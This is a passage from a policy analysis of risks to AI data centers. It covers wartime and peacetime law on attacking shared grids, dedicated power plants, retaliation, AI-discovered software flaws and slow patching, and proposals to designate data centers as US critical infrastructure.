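An attack on a shared grid rarely affects only its intended target. The September 2025 attack in Berlin, for example, also affected residents. Long outages in cold weather can kill people, and Texas health officials attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 storm. These cases are strong evidence that attacks on a shared supply can harm people with no connection to AI.

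Disrupting a cluster can also harm other organizations that rely on its services. The American Security Project counts more than 440 uses of AI in the US public sector that serve as the main basis for important decisions. Losing power would also interrupt those services, adding to the damage a blackout does to homes and hospitals. Disrupting a site that only trains new models would harm far fewer outside users.

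The main wartime treaty on these questions is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. China and Russia are parties. The United States is not, but it accepts a similar definition of a lawful target. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, which armed forces may not attack.

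The treaty has no "dual-use" category, although people often use the term for power stations and data centers because soldiers and civilians both rely on them. A power station that supplies an air base and a town can be a military objective. The attacker must still take precautions and call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If two targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians less.

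In 2024 the International Criminal Court applied these rules to attacks on electricity, issuing arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power system. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed at civilian objects and that, where a target might have been military, the harm to civilians would clearly have been excessive. The warrants serve as a warning but not as settled precedent, because the court has not tried any of the four.

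Whether an AI data center is a lawful target depends on its use. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that US forces used AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran. A data center that runs such tools during a war could well be a military objective. Attacking a site that is only training a future model would be harder to justify, because the treaty requires a definite advantage now and the fear behind MAIM is that a rival will dominate later.

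The treaty gives some parts of the supply extra protection. It restricts attacks on nuclear power stations if the attacks could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, which would matter for a campus beside a reactor. It also protects drinking water installations that civilians need to survive, and a city's waterworks may supply both homes and a data center's cooling towers.

Most of the sabotage that MAIM theorists describe would happen in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not apply. Destroying a substation would still be a crime in the country where it stood, and would probably violate that country's sovereignty if another state was behind it. Whether the attack also counted as a use of force would depend mainly on the scale of the damage. In 2015, government experts from countries including China, Russia and the United States agreed that states should not intentionally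 damage critical infrastructure with cyberattacks. That commitment is voluntary, and Russian hackers cut power in Ukraine within six months.

### Dedicated power plants

If a campus has its own power plant and no grid connection, an attack on the plant would not black out homes or hospitals. This arrangement protects the public, but, like a remote location, it may also remove one of a rival's reasons not to attack.

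The plant's legal status would generally follow the data center's. A plant that serves only a civilian data center is also civilian, but if the data center is a military objective, the plant may become one because it keeps the computers running. Its workers remain civilians either way, and an attacker has to take them into account.

The distinction is less clear when a plant also serves the public or, like two in Texas, has to return its output to the grid in an emergency. An attack during a regional shortage could then take power away from homes, even if the plant normally supplied only a data center.

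### Retaliation

There is little evidence about how a government would respond to either kind of attack on an AI project. When attackers damaged equipment at Polish energy sites in 2025, Poland did not respond with military force. The United States has responded to the hacking group Volt Typhoon by warning its victims and disrupting the network of devices it hijacked, but the group did not cut anyone's power. These cases suggest that a limited attack might not start a war, but they offer little guidance on how a government would respond to losing a gigawatt campus during a race that it and the attacker's government both considered vital.

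Attacking a grid that the data center shares with the public probably makes a severe response more likely, since voters notice a blackout and the United States has not ruled out a nuclear response to some cyberattacks. Secretly tampering with a cluster carries less immediate risk because the victim may never discover it. If the victim did, though, its leaders might see sabotage of their most advanced AI project as more threatening than a local power cut.

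### AI that finds software flaws

AI systems have become very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found less than 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026. By October, Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in important software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

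Fixing the flaws takes longer. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given industry partners access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. It also reports some of the flaws it finds to the volunteers and companies who maintain open-source software, and lists them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent.

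The true share of flaws patched is probably higher. By the end of November, Anthropic counted 629 of 5,087 flaws as patched, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes. The total was also 5,087 on November 2, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), so some of the increase in patches may come from a new way of counting rather than rapid repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

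A long list of flaws also doesn't mean that hackers are using them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 flaws whose official catalog entries credit Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

None of these figures measures how fast utilities install fixes, but there are good reasons to expect delays. A control system may run continuously for years, and its owner often has to wait for the manufacturer to approve an update and then for a safe time to install it. The American Security Project reports that industrial control software with known flaws remains in wide use, and that most water systems serving major data center clusters have few IT staff and outdated control systems.

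A utility that rushes a patch into its control system could cause the outage it is trying to prevent. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) mentions recent software outages in aviation and banking that reportedly came from hasty fixes for flaws found by AI. Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, said no cyberattack was tied to the halt in US flights. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports his concern that the many flaws found by AI may have distracted people from preparing for other failures.

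An AI company can use the best models to find flaws in its own code and can install many of the fixes itself, while a small utility has to wait for others to supply fixes and has fewer staff to install them. AI is therefore likely to make electricity and cooling supplies easier to attack relative to the cluster, at least until utilities catch up. But AI companies run huge amounts of new and open-source software, and a single missed flaw can be enough to let an attacker in.

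The effect on outages may be smaller. Volt Typhoon relies heavily on stolen passwords, and software fixes do little to stop their use. An attacker who finds a flaw must still work out how to damage a transformer, and the flaw doesn't affect how long a replacement takes to arrive.

### Who is responsible for protection

AI data centers are not among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the US government recognizes. As the American Security Project pointed out in June 2026, this leaves no federal agency responsible for studying new risks to data centers and leading the response to an attack on one. Security inspections generally cover the data center site, while other regulators oversee the power and water systems that supply it.

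The British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy and water. It promised operators more help in preparing for and recovering from serious incidents. The designation did not by itself set binding security standards, so it is stronger evidence that the government considers the sector a priority than that data centers are well protected.

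The United States had not followed by late November 2026. Boguslaw reported on November 20 that industry groups were still pushing for a designation. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from Rep. Obernolte's office released in June, includes a section calling for a report on the security of model weights and data centers, a much smaller step than designation.

CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector. The sector's parts must share common functions, their disruption must have debilitating effects, existing rules must leave important risks unmanaged, and it must benefit from coordination with the government. ARI argues that AI passes all four. The case is strongest on the third, because the existing security standard may not cover a substation that serves a single campus.

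ARI would count transmission lines and power plants built for AI data centers as part of the new sector, giving one agency a view of both the computers and their dedicated supply. But a substation that also serves a town would presumably remain in the energy sector, and a city waterworks in the water sector. The American Security Project therefore also wants a permanent body to coordinate the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and AI data centers.

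A former homeland security official told Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, that a designation gives companies access to federal help, often free, including threat intelligence and support after an incident. The official also expected agencies to fight over who would lead. Critics interviewed by Boguslaw say the designation would mainly help companies and the police share information about people who oppose AI.

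ARI and the American Security Project both want CISA to lead, but the agency has lost capacity. Under President Trump, it has lost about a third of its staff and cut back its help to infrastructure operators, according to McKay (*Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, 2026). The White House also left the agency out of a new AI task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the administration has also scaled back Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, which now mainly sorts reports and removes duplicates.

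For now, most of the responsibility falls on data center owners and their utilities. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, warns that foreign adversaries could manipulate the control systems data centers depend on, and recommends precautions at every stage of a project. An owner can follow that advice on its own site, but to protect a utility's substation or a city's pumping station, it has to persuade the utility or the city to act, and probably help pay for the work.
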